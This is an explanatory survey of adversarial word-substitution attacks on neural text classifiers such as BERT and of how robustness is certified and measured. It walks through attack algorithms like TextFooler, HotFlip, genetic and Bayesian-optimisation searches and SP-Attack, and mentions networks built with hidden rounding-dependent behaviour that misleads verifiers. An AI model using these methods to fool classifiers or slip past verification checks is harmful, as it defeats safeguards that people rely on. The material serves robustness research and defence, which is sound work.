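# Testing and certifying text classifiers against adversarial word substitutions

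## What robustness to word substitution means and how it is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed list of classes, for instance film reviews into positive and negative ones. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They are often accurate, but replacing a few words with near-synonyms can change their answer, although a human reader would see no change of meaning. An adversarial word substitution is a replacement that someone has chosen to change the classifier's answer in this way. A classifier is robust on a given text if it gives the right answer for every combination of the allowed replacements.

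Researchers either search for a combination of substitutions that causes an error or try to prove mathematically that none exists. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof, and a failed proof does not show that an error exists. These limitations cause much of the difficulty in comparing training methods, especially in deciding whether training on randomly altered texts gives the same robustness as training on proved bounds. Training on randomly altered texts takes little computation, while training on proved bounds is slower and tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary texts.

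### From a film review to a label

Researchers often test robustness on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 labelled film reviews. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". The paper's ordinarily trained network correctly labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

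A network first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector of numbers (300 in these experiments, from a published collection called GloVe). Words with similar uses have similar vectors. Further layers combine the vectors into one score per class, called a logit, and the decision rule picks the class with the largest logit. Suppose the logits for the original review are 2.1 for negative and 0.8 for positive. The output is "negative" by a margin of 1.3, or a confidence of about 79% after the usual conversion to probabilities. The vectors for "found" and "discovered" are close but not identical, so swapping the words changes the input to the later layers and can change the logits. If the logits change to 1.0 for negative and 1.2 for positive, the output becomes "positive".

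Margins can also define robustness. In work on images, De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, subtracts each wrong class's logit from the right class's logit and takes the smallest value of each difference over all allowed alterations. If all these minima are above zero, no allowed alteration changes the answer.

### The set of allowed texts

Let a text x consist of the words x₁ to x_L. The substitution set S(x, i) holds the words that may stand at position i, including the original word xᵢ. The perturbation set holds every text that takes one word from each substitution set:

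B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }

The choices at different positions are independent, so the numbers of options multiply. A five-word sentence with three alternatives for each word has four options at each position, counting the original word, and therefore 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. Film reviews can be hundreds of words long, and Jia and colleagues calculated a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review, with a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A review reaches the median with 33 words that have eight alternatives each. A computer that tested a billion versions a second would take some 300 trillion years to test 10³¹ versions.

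The word lists in that experiment are based on a scheme that Alzantot and colleagues proposed in 2018. A word's substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a space of "counter-fitted" vectors, which keep antonyms far apart. A language model then removes substitutes that make the text much less probable. In the original scheme, each replacement changed the options for the next one, so a word could drift from its original meaning and the full perturbation set was hard to define. Jia and colleagues therefore built all the lists from the original sentence and allowed one replacement per position.

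Another of their calculations shows how far drift can go. They merged every word with its neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours and so on, and 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that treated each group as one word would be perfectly robust, but it would be nearly useless for judging reviews because it could not tell those four words apart.

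*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still use this definition, with the same product set, though *S-GBT* looks for the eight neighbours among ordinary GloVe vectors. The same formula can therefore describe different word lists, and only human readers can judge whether a given list preserves meaning.

### Threat models

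A threat model specifies which alterations an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by whether they alter characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture. It also separates white-box attackers, who have the network's parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only query it. The errors an attack finds can depend on this access, but a proof of robustness that covers every allowed text holds against both kinds of attacker.

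The product set lets every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead allowed at most δ changes. In the five-word sentence above, a limit of one change leaves 16 versions and a limit of two leaves 106. They applied the limit to synonyms and, separately, to typing errors in which an adjacent key replaces a character. They tested mainly on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. Up to three synonym replacements gave at most 5,136 versions of an SST sentence, and up to three typing errors gave at most 1,436,026, few enough for a computer to try them all. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, is also designed for changes to a few words.

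Proof methods often replace the list of texts with a region of embedding space, such as a box or ball around the original vectors, or the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of all altered texts. Nearly all of the infinitely many points in such a region correspond to no text. If the region covers the whole perturbation set, a proof for the region holds for every text in the set. An error in the region is harder to interpret, because the point where it occurs may not correspond to any text. A small ball around the original can exclude many of the substitutions that an attacker would try, and a proof for that ball does not cover them.

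### Four measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly in every version in the perturbation set. For long texts nobody can compute robust accuracy by trial, so researchers enclose it between two numbers that they can compute. Attack accuracy is the share still correct after a particular attack has searched for an error, and certified accuracy is the share for which a proof covers every version. The four always stand in this order:

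certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The first inequality holds because a text with a valid proof is robust. The second holds because no attack that stays within the perturbation set can succeed on a robust text. The third holds because the original text belongs to its own perturbation set, so a text that the classifier gets wrong before any substitution also counts as a failure under attack.

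Accuracy under attack can be much higher than exact robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on SST, allowing up to three typing errors per sentence. The network classified 79.8% of the unaltered sentences correctly, and 36.5% after HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose its changes. Testing every allowed version of each sentence lowered the figure to 10.3%, the exact robust accuracy, so the attack alone would have overstated robustness more than threefold.

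All of this assumes that the attacker stays within the stated set of substitutions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the related result that a model's vulnerability is at most one minus its robustness when attacks stay close to the original input. The proof does not cover prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts new instructions into the input.

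The four numbers must also refer to the same test texts. Bouri and colleagues select 1,000 texts that the classifier already labels correctly and report the share that survives an attack. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, one of their networks has a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an accuracy under attack of 90.7%, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same texts. Multiplying them gives about 57% of all test texts, the figure to compare with other work. In their introduction, they also call the 90.7% certified robust accuracy, but it comes from an attack, which cannot rule out errors on versions it did not try. It is also not a reliable upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack drew its substitutes from a different source than the perturbation set in their definition.

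### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness for one text at a time. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let it return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the classifier is robust whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the classifier is robust. Trying every version of the text is both sound and complete. An attack can also serve as a verifier that returns "true" when it finds no error. Szász and colleagues point out that this is complete, since an attack never finds an error where none exists, but unsound, since it can miss one.

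Certified accuracy requires a sound verifier. Completeness is also desirable, but the running time of a verifier that is both sound and complete can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Much work on text therefore uses sound but incomplete verifiers, such as interval bound methods, which compute a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network.

A toy case shows how such a verifier can fail on a robust text. Suppose a word and its only allowed substitute have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier's margin is the sum of the two coordinates minus 0.5. Both words give a margin of 0.5, so the classifier is robust on this text. An interval verifier uses only the fact that each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. That range includes (0, 0), where the margin is −0.5, so the verifier cannot issue a certificate, even though neither word has that vector.

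This gap matters for data augmentation, which is training on randomly altered copies of the training texts. One network that Jia and colleagues trained this way on IMDB had an attack accuracy of 35.2% and a certified accuracy of 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could lie anywhere in between. They note that a stronger attack might lower the first figure and that the interval bounds might be loose.

Even a sound proof applies to the network as a function of real numbers, but deployed programs round their calculations. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on these rounding differences, and the networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately, so the result is more worrying for people who verify networks from untrusted sources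 than for people who verify networks they trained themselves.

### Hard samples and adversarial samples

A hard sample is an unaltered text that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. An adversarial sample is a text that someone has altered, within the allowed changes, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Definitions of adversarial samples often assume that the classifier labeled the original text correctly, as in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024). If the classifier got the original wrong, no attack is needed, but the text still lowers robust accuracy.

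Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, measured difficulty by recording the probability of the correct label after each pass through the training data. They called texts hard to learn if this probability stayed low throughout, and ambiguous if it fluctuated strongly. Many of the hard-to-learn texts had the wrong label, a source of error unrelated to synonyms. They applied these measurements to training texts, but *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that the same measurements work on held-out test texts.

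The same string of words can be both hard and adversarial. A reviewer might write "I've finally discovered a movie worse than" unprompted, and a network that mislabels the altered review would mislabel an identical one from a real reviewer. The difference lies in how the text was produced. Hard samples are also promising starting points for an attack, because a small change can flip a prediction that has a small margin. Experiments on images are consistent with this. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used synthetic images and found that 53% of the misclassified unaltered samples lay very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of samples in general. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial changes raise the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones.

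For text, the overlap between inputs that are vulnerable to attack and inputs that are already hard depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. Jia and colleagues examined reviews that their networks labelled correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it. The ordinarily trained network had been more than 70% confident in the correct label for 92% of these reviews, compared with 87% for the network trained with data augmentation and 14% for the network trained on proved bounds. Most of the reviews that still fooled this last network were already close to being hard for it, whereas high confidence gave the other two little protection.

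Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, likewise found that low confidence is a poor guide to which texts have a predicted label that an attack can flip with a small change. On SST, a detector based on confidence reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.24, compared with 0.46 for a detector trained to find such texts. Two attacks with different rules for choosing substitutes also ranked the texts very differently, with rank correlations below 0.2. A text is therefore vulnerable only relative to a particular classifier and set of allowed changes.

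### What the training methods minimise

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Data augmentation reduces the loss on randomly altered copies of the training texts. Adversarial training reduces it on altered texts that an attack selects to raise the loss. Certified training reduces a proved upper bound on the highest loss of any text in the perturbation set.

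De Palma describes adversarial and certified training as approximating the same worst-case loss, the first from below and the second from above. Adversarial training reduces the loss on texts that an attack has found, which is only a lower bound, so the worst case may remain much higher. Certified training reduces an upper bound, which the worst case can't exceed, but it also penalises the gap between the two, which helps explain why accuracy on ordinary texts suffers. The loss on a randomly altered copy is also a lower bound, usually a weaker one because the copy wasn't selected for its loss. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues added four such copies per training text. That is a small sample of 1,024 possible versions and practically none of 10³¹, so whatever robustness data augmentation gives on long reviews has to come from the network generalising to combinations it never saw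 in training.

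## Tests that search for a damaging substitution

An attack test starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an allowed version that it labels wrongly. Most word-level attacks rank the words by their influence on the classifier's output, propose substitutes for the most influential word, discard those that fail a check of meaning or grammar, and submit the remaining versions to the classifier. Each submission is called a query. If no version changes the label, the attack keeps the most damaging substitute and tries substitutes for the next word.

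Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. Attack accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack succeeds on 80% of the texts the classifier got right, its attack accuracy is 18%.

### Greedy search

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's probabilities. TextFooler first scores each word by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. The attack skips function words such as "the" and works through the others from the highest score down.

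For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 neighbours in the space of counter-fitted vectors and drops those with a different part of speech. It then uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, to remove versions whose meaning differs too much from the original. It queries the classifier with the remaining versions. If any of them change the label, it returns the one among those that is most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that gives the correct label the lowest probability and moves to the next word.

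Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further for a particular task. On IMDB, the attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with an average of 166 queries. When the researchers changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by rank, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3%.

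TextFooler is a greedy search that never revisits a word it has replaced. Suppose the first word of a text has two substitutes, A and B, and the second word has one. A lowers the classifier's margin from 1.0 to 0.4 and B lowers it only to 0.7, so the attack keeps A. Replacing the second word then lowers the margin to 0.2, and the attack fails. B combined with the second replacement would have lowered the margin to −0.3, a misclassification, but a greedy search never tries that pair. In the five-word sentence with 1,024 versions, such a search examines at most 16.

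### Gradients and populations

White-box attackers can replace many queries with one calculation. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each word as a vector with one slot per vocabulary item, holding a 1 in the slot of the word that is present and 0 elsewhere. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss J changes as each slot changes. Replacing word a with word b at position i should therefore raise the loss by about

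∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

One forward and one backward pass through the network yield this estimate for every replacement at every position. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the two words, so the attacker still has to run the classifier on the altered text. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step.

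Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change characters, and it succeeded on 98% of texts against a character-level classifier of news articles. For a word-level classifier, they required each replacement to have a vector close to the original word's and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, the attack found only 41 adversarial sentences with one or two changes, 2% of the SST test sentences that the network had labelled correctly. The success rate alone does not show whether the network was robust or the filters removed most of the damaging versions.

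The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with 60 altered copies of the text and uses neither gradients nor a fixed order for replacing words. To make each copy, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours. It lists substitutes by the scheme that Jia and colleagues later adapted, keeps the four that fit the context best, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. If no copy changes the classifier's answer, the attack picks pairs of copies as parents, favouring those that gave the wrong label a higher probability. Each child takes each word at random from one parent or the other and then receives one more substitution. The best copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack stops if it has not succeeded after 20 generations.

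Alzantot and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words in a film review. Within these limits, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews, which they had cut to 100 words, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy attack that used the same substitution step without a population succeeded on 52%. The genetic attack succeeded on 70% of pairs of short sentences, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

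Later tests often run the version of the genetic attack in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks. This version keeps the original population size, number of generations and 20% limit, but does not replace a word it has already replaced. This rule limits drift but also shrinks the set of texts the attack can search for an error. Two success rates for "the genetic attack" may therefore refer to different perturbation sets.

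### Bayesian optimization as an attack

Greedy attacks save queries by ignoring most combinations of substitutions, while genetic attacks explore more combinations but need many queries. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, reduced the number of queries with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the maximum of a function using few evaluations. Here the function takes a text and returns the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. This value is negative while the classifier is correct, and the attack succeeds when it reaches zero. The search can choose any combination of words from the substitution sets, and it can change a word again after replacing it.

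The method fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical approximation of g, to the queries made so far. Lee and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores of all texts as jointly normal random variables. For a new text s, it gives both a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. If X̂ denotes the texts already queried and Ŷ their scores, the prediction is

μ(s) + K(s, X̂) [K(X̂, X̂) + σₙ²I]⁻¹ (Ŷ − μ(X̂))

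The first term is a baseline guess. The second corrects it by the amounts by which the observed scores differed from their own baselines, with more weight on texts similar to s. The term σₙ² allows for noise. The function K, called the kernel, measures the similarity of two texts:

K(s, s′) = σ² ∏ᵢ exp(−1[wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ] / βᵢ)

The bracket equals 1 where the texts have different words at position i and 0 where they agree. A different word at that position multiplies the similarity by 0.61 if βᵢ is 2, and by 0.14 if βᵢ is 0.5. A small βᵢ marks a position where changes matter. The attack re-estimates these values as it gets more results, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once. The kernel depends only on whether two words differ, so it treats any two substitutes for "found" as equally far apart, however close their meanings.

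To choose the next query, the attack calculates the expected improvement of each candidate over the best score so far, g*:

EI(s) = E[max(g(s) − g*, 0)]

Suppose the best score so far is −0.4. One candidate has a predicted score of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Their expected improvements are about 0.008 and 0.23, so the second is the better query despite its lower predicted score. Its larger standard deviation gives it a real chance of being above zero, while the first candidate's score will almost certainly be close to its prediction.

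The attack considers candidates that differ by one word from the best text so far, and it queries several at once. Because the highest-scoring candidates tend to resemble each other, it picks a varied batch of them. Varying the batch raised the success rate on news articles from 74.3% to 83.2% against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The gain against BERT was smaller, from 75.9% to 77.4%.

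The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of past queries. To handle long texts, Lee and colleagues divide the text into blocks of consecutive words and search one block at a time, with a query limit for each. In the first round, the attack orders the blocks by how much the score changes when it deletes each one. In later rounds, it orders them by the sum of 1/βᵢ over each block's positions. It fits the surrogate for each block to a limited number of the queries made while searching that block, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. After finding an error, the attack uses further queries to look for an adversarial text with fewer changes.

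Lee and colleagues compared their attack with each earlier one, using the earlier attack's word list and query limit. PWWS is a greedy attack that uses WordNet, a database of synonyms. PSO (particle swarm optimization) moves a population of texts towards the best versions found so far and uses HowNet, a database that breaks words into units of meaning. AG News is a set of short news articles on four topics. The results against BERT follow.

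| Texts | Word list | Earlier attack | Success rate, earlier attack | Success rate, Bayesian attack | Mean queries, earlier attack | Mean queries, Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% | 77.4% | 367 | 217 |
| AG News | Counter-fitted vectors | TextFooler | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
| AG News | HowNet | PSO | 67.2% | 70.8% | 65,860 | 5,176 |
| IMDB | WordNet | PWWS | 97.6% | 99.6% | 1,672 | 449 |
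| IMDB | Counter-fitted vectors | TextFooler | 99.1% | 99.6% | 712 | 339 |
| IMDB | HowNet | PSO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 113,343 | 352 |

The Bayesian attack consistently used fewer queries, but it did not always succeed more often. In several other comparisons, including all three on an LSTM for film-review sentences, the success rates were equal. The difference in queries was also smaller against a later greedy attack designed to use few queries. On IMDB with WordNet substitutes, that attack needed 557 queries on average and the Bayesian attack needed 372.

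### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that the classifier correctly labelled the versions of the text that were tested. Word substitutions can produce so many versions of a typical film review that even a thousand queries test almost none of them.

Lee and colleagues' results on AG News show that even a strong attack misses some errors. Using the same word list on 500 articles, PWWS found errors on 267 and the Bayesian attack on 363. Both succeeded on 262, leaving five articles where only PWWS found an error and 101 where only the Bayesian attack did. Together they found errors on 368, about 79% of the articles that BERT had labelled correctly. Because one successful attack is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on a text, testers can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by combining attacks and counting a text as a failure if any of them succeeds.

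Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated the effects of the search method from those of the allowed substitutions. They attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 Yelp reviews, using several search methods and three word lists, each with its own filters. The same beam search succeeded on 42.7% of the reviews when substitutes came from counter-fitted neighbours, 67.3% when they came from WordNet and 95.6% when they came from HowNet. With the counter-fitted list, success rates ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2% across search methods. A low success rate may therefore reflect a short word list or a strict filter more than a robust classifier.

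Filters can change an attack's results even when the search method and word list stay the same. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence encoder from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. The extra errors included texts with unsuitable words, so a lower accuracy under attack is not necessarily a better measurement. Yoo and colleagues object to Jin and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack because the two attacks used different filters. The reported success rates on IMDB, 99.7% and 97.0%, therefore do not show which search method is better.

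Query limits affect the score too. On Yelp with counter-fitted neighbours, a greedy attack that ranked words by masking them succeeded on 33.2% of reviews with an average of 187 queries per success. The widest beam search needed 5,546 queries to reach 42.7%, and particle swarm optimization needed 20,279 to reach 47.2%. Attacks that rank words first do well under a tight limit, but slower searches overtake them when the limit rises. A tester who stops after a few hundred queries will report a higher attack accuracy than one who continues, for the same classifier and allowed texts. The genetic attack fared poorly in this comparison, using more queries than the widest beam search in 11 of 15 settings and achieving a higher success rate in only one.

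Yoo and colleagues found a smaller benefit from ranking words than Jin and colleagues had. With counter-fitted neighbours on Yelp, replacing words in random order succeeded on 29.9% of reviews, only a few points below the ranked attack. Ranking matters most when the attacker may change only a few words, and the two experiments set different limits on this. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, so a random choice wasted changes on unimportant words, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text.

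### Errors from changing one word

Many successful attacks need to change only one word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024; published in *Expert Systems* in July 2025) examined the output of three earlier attacks on BERT. One of them, CLARE, uses a language model to propose changes, and 66% of its adversarial film-review sentences differed from the original by one word. The same words also recurred. For example, inserting "online" made the classifier label several business articles as technology articles.

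The study defines a word's flip capability, κ, as the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when that word replaces some word in the text. Robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is one minus the average κ over the vocabulary. Computing κ exactly means trying each of about 30,000 words at every position of every text, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for MR. 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts in AG News and 12.4% in MR. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip as much as 38.7% in AG News and 49.4% in MR.

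These figures include substitutions that change a text's meaning or make it less fluent. If a classifier changes its answer when "terrible" replaces "wonderful", that counts as a flip, although a good classifier should change its answer in that case. The values of κ measure sensitivity to arbitrary words, and the figures for near-synonyms could be far lower. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), MIT's account of the work, describes the result for the top words differently, stating that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all flips. The average word on MR flips about 16% of the texts, so even if every word in the top 0.1% flipped every text, those words would account for less than 1% of all flips.

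Xu and colleagues used the measurements to build an attack, SP-Attack. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ, tries them at different positions, and selects from the successful versions by fluency and similarity to the original. An attack counts as successful only if a sentence encoder scores the two texts' similarity above 0.8. SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts that BERT had labelled correctly, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler. SP-Attack can insert words that are not synonyms of the ones they replace, so the errors it finds can lie outside the perturbation sets that certified training covers.

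The study also found that training on random substitutions did not reliably make classifiers more robust. When the researchers trained BERT further on copies of texts in which a random word had replaced one of the originals, SP-Attack's success rate on AG News fell from 82.7% to 66.2%. Their own method, SP-Defense, lowered it to 33.7% by mixing such copies with others in which they used the gradient to choose a damaging word. On MR, random copies raised the success rate against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 73.2% to 92.2%, while SP-Defense left it almost unchanged at 73.4%.

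The gain from SP-Defense was also smaller on new texts. For BERT on MR, the estimate of ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on a sample of the training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on the test set. These estimates are upper bounds, because the fast algorithm that produces them stops searching for flips after a run of failures.

### A benchmark of defences

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested the robustness of eight training methods on six datasets. They attacked entire test sets, whereas many earlier studies had used small samples. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger from *TextAttack* with default settings; TextBugger can also alter characters. On SST, ordinarily trained BERT had 91.5% clean accuracy and 6.6% attack accuracy under TextFooler. PGD, a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors in damaging directions without choosing actual words, raised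 attack accuracy to 8.7%. On a related network, it made training six times slower.

Temperature scaling during training gave much larger gains and added about 10% to training time. This method divides the logits by a constant, here 10, before converting them to probabilities. BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 41.6%, while its clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 91.7%. Wang and Lin's own variant, which raises the temperature slightly when the network is uncertain, reached 43.3% under attack. With their settings, the temperature for two classes varies only between 10 and about 10.5, so the two methods are nearly the same.

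Both attacks use the classifier's probabilities to decide which words to replace. If a network is almost 100% confident in every answer, deleting a word hardly changes its output, so the attack has little to guide it even where errors exist. Wang and Lin discuss earlier work by Raina and colleagues that calls this an illusion of robustness, and they say that temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, counters it. But a network can offset the division by learning larger logits, and if testers then attack it without the division, its confidence may be more extreme than before. An attack accuracy of 41.6% could therefore mean that the network has fewer errors or that its errors are harder to find. To check, testers could rescale the probabilities before the attack or try adversarial texts found by attacking a different network.

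The choice of attacks also limits the benchmark. Wang and Lin note that *TextAttack* offered only methods from before 2021, so their figures do not include the Bayesian attack. That attack found errors on more AG News texts than TextFooler did when both used the same word list.

Wang and Lin also left generative language models out of the attack tests. In preliminary experiments, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B classified unaltered texts less accurately than BERT and similar networks, and they argue that a high attack accuracy means little when clean accuracy is poor. Both models date from 2024 and were small for their time, so this result is a poor guide to the language models that people use as classifiers in 2026. The same attacks can test such models if the service returns class probabilities. TextFooler and the genetic attack use those probabilities to guide their search, so a low success rate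 against a service that returns only a label would be weak evidence of robustness.

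## Human judgements of the substituted texts

Attack results and robustness proofs both assume that every text in the perturbation set has the same correct label as the original. To check this, some studies ask readers to label the altered text. Others ask whether it still means the same as the original or whether it looks computer-altered. A certificate only requires the correct label to stay the same. If "motorbike" replaces "ride" in a favourable film review, the meaning changes and the sentence sounds odd, but the review can be just as favourable.

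### How researchers build substitution sets

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. PWWS, the greedy attack, takes synonyms from WordNet for any sense of the word it replaces. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "I highly recommend it", where "commend" fits the intended sense of "recommend" but "urge" belongs to another. They examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG News articles. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the article used, and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. A program labelled the sense of each word, so some of the mismatches may be labelling errors.

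Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the 30 nearest counter-fitted vectors to each word they checked. On average, however, only 0.22 of the 30 neighbours were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. WordNet listed none of these relations for the remaining 27 or so. No human raters judged those words, so some may still be acceptable substitutes. The eight nearest neighbours that Jia and colleagues use are probably better than the nearest 30.

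Paraphrase databases such as PPDB pair English expressions that share a translation in another language. They can include everyday equivalents that a dictionary leaves out, but they can also pair unrelated words when the foreign word is ambiguous. For example, the Spanish "banco" can mean "bank" or "bench".

Masked language models propose words that fit a gap in a sentence. "Good" and "terrible" both fit the gap in "The film was ___", so a good fit is weak evidence that a substitute keeps the original meaning. Chiang and Lee counted an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms among BERT's top 30 proposals for a masked word. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) instead used large language models to propose synonyms, and both human raters and GPT-4 scored the resulting texts higher than those from earlier attacks.

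Filters then remove some of the unsuitable words. Jia and colleagues use a language model to compare the substitute with the original word in a window of six words on either side. They keep the substitute if

log P(altered window) ≥ log P(original window) − 5

The altered passage can be up to e⁵ (about 148) times less probable than the original. The published examples still include "toughest" in place of "worst" and "unthinkable" in place of "incredible".

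Filters based on sentence encoders also miss many changes of meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the similarity score fell about as much as it did with synonyms. When they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, while attacks often use a threshold of 0.85 or lower. Grammar checkers miss errors too. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text.

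How an attack applies a filter can matter as much as the threshold. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) noticed in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler compared each new version with the previous one, so the text could drift from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original instead, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

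### Judgements of meaning

Jin and colleagues say TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people assign. A later review of such studies reports that their human evaluation had two participants. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues repeated the check with paid online workers. For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful adversarial texts. Workers saw the original and altered passages side by side, with differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

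TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed for a valid example. They avoided asking whether the original and substituted texts were "similar", because people tend to call long passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge single substitutions from four attacks. For each attack, ten workers judged each of 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 within an eleven-word stretch of text, rating from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the substitution preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that swapping "good" for "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers clarified the instructions and added test questions to catch careless answers. With context, TextFooler's substitutions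 averaged 3.47, and 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). PWWS averaged 3.83 without context but 2.70 with it, as one would expect if many of its synonyms match the wrong sense of the original word.

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete adversarial texts were valid, meaning that every substitution in them reached the threshold. If a share p of substitutions is valid and an attack changes i words with probability p(i), the estimate is

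P(valid text) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · pⁱ

With p at 24%, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one change, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. The overall estimates of the share of valid texts were about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model. These estimates are the basis for the paper's conclusion that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

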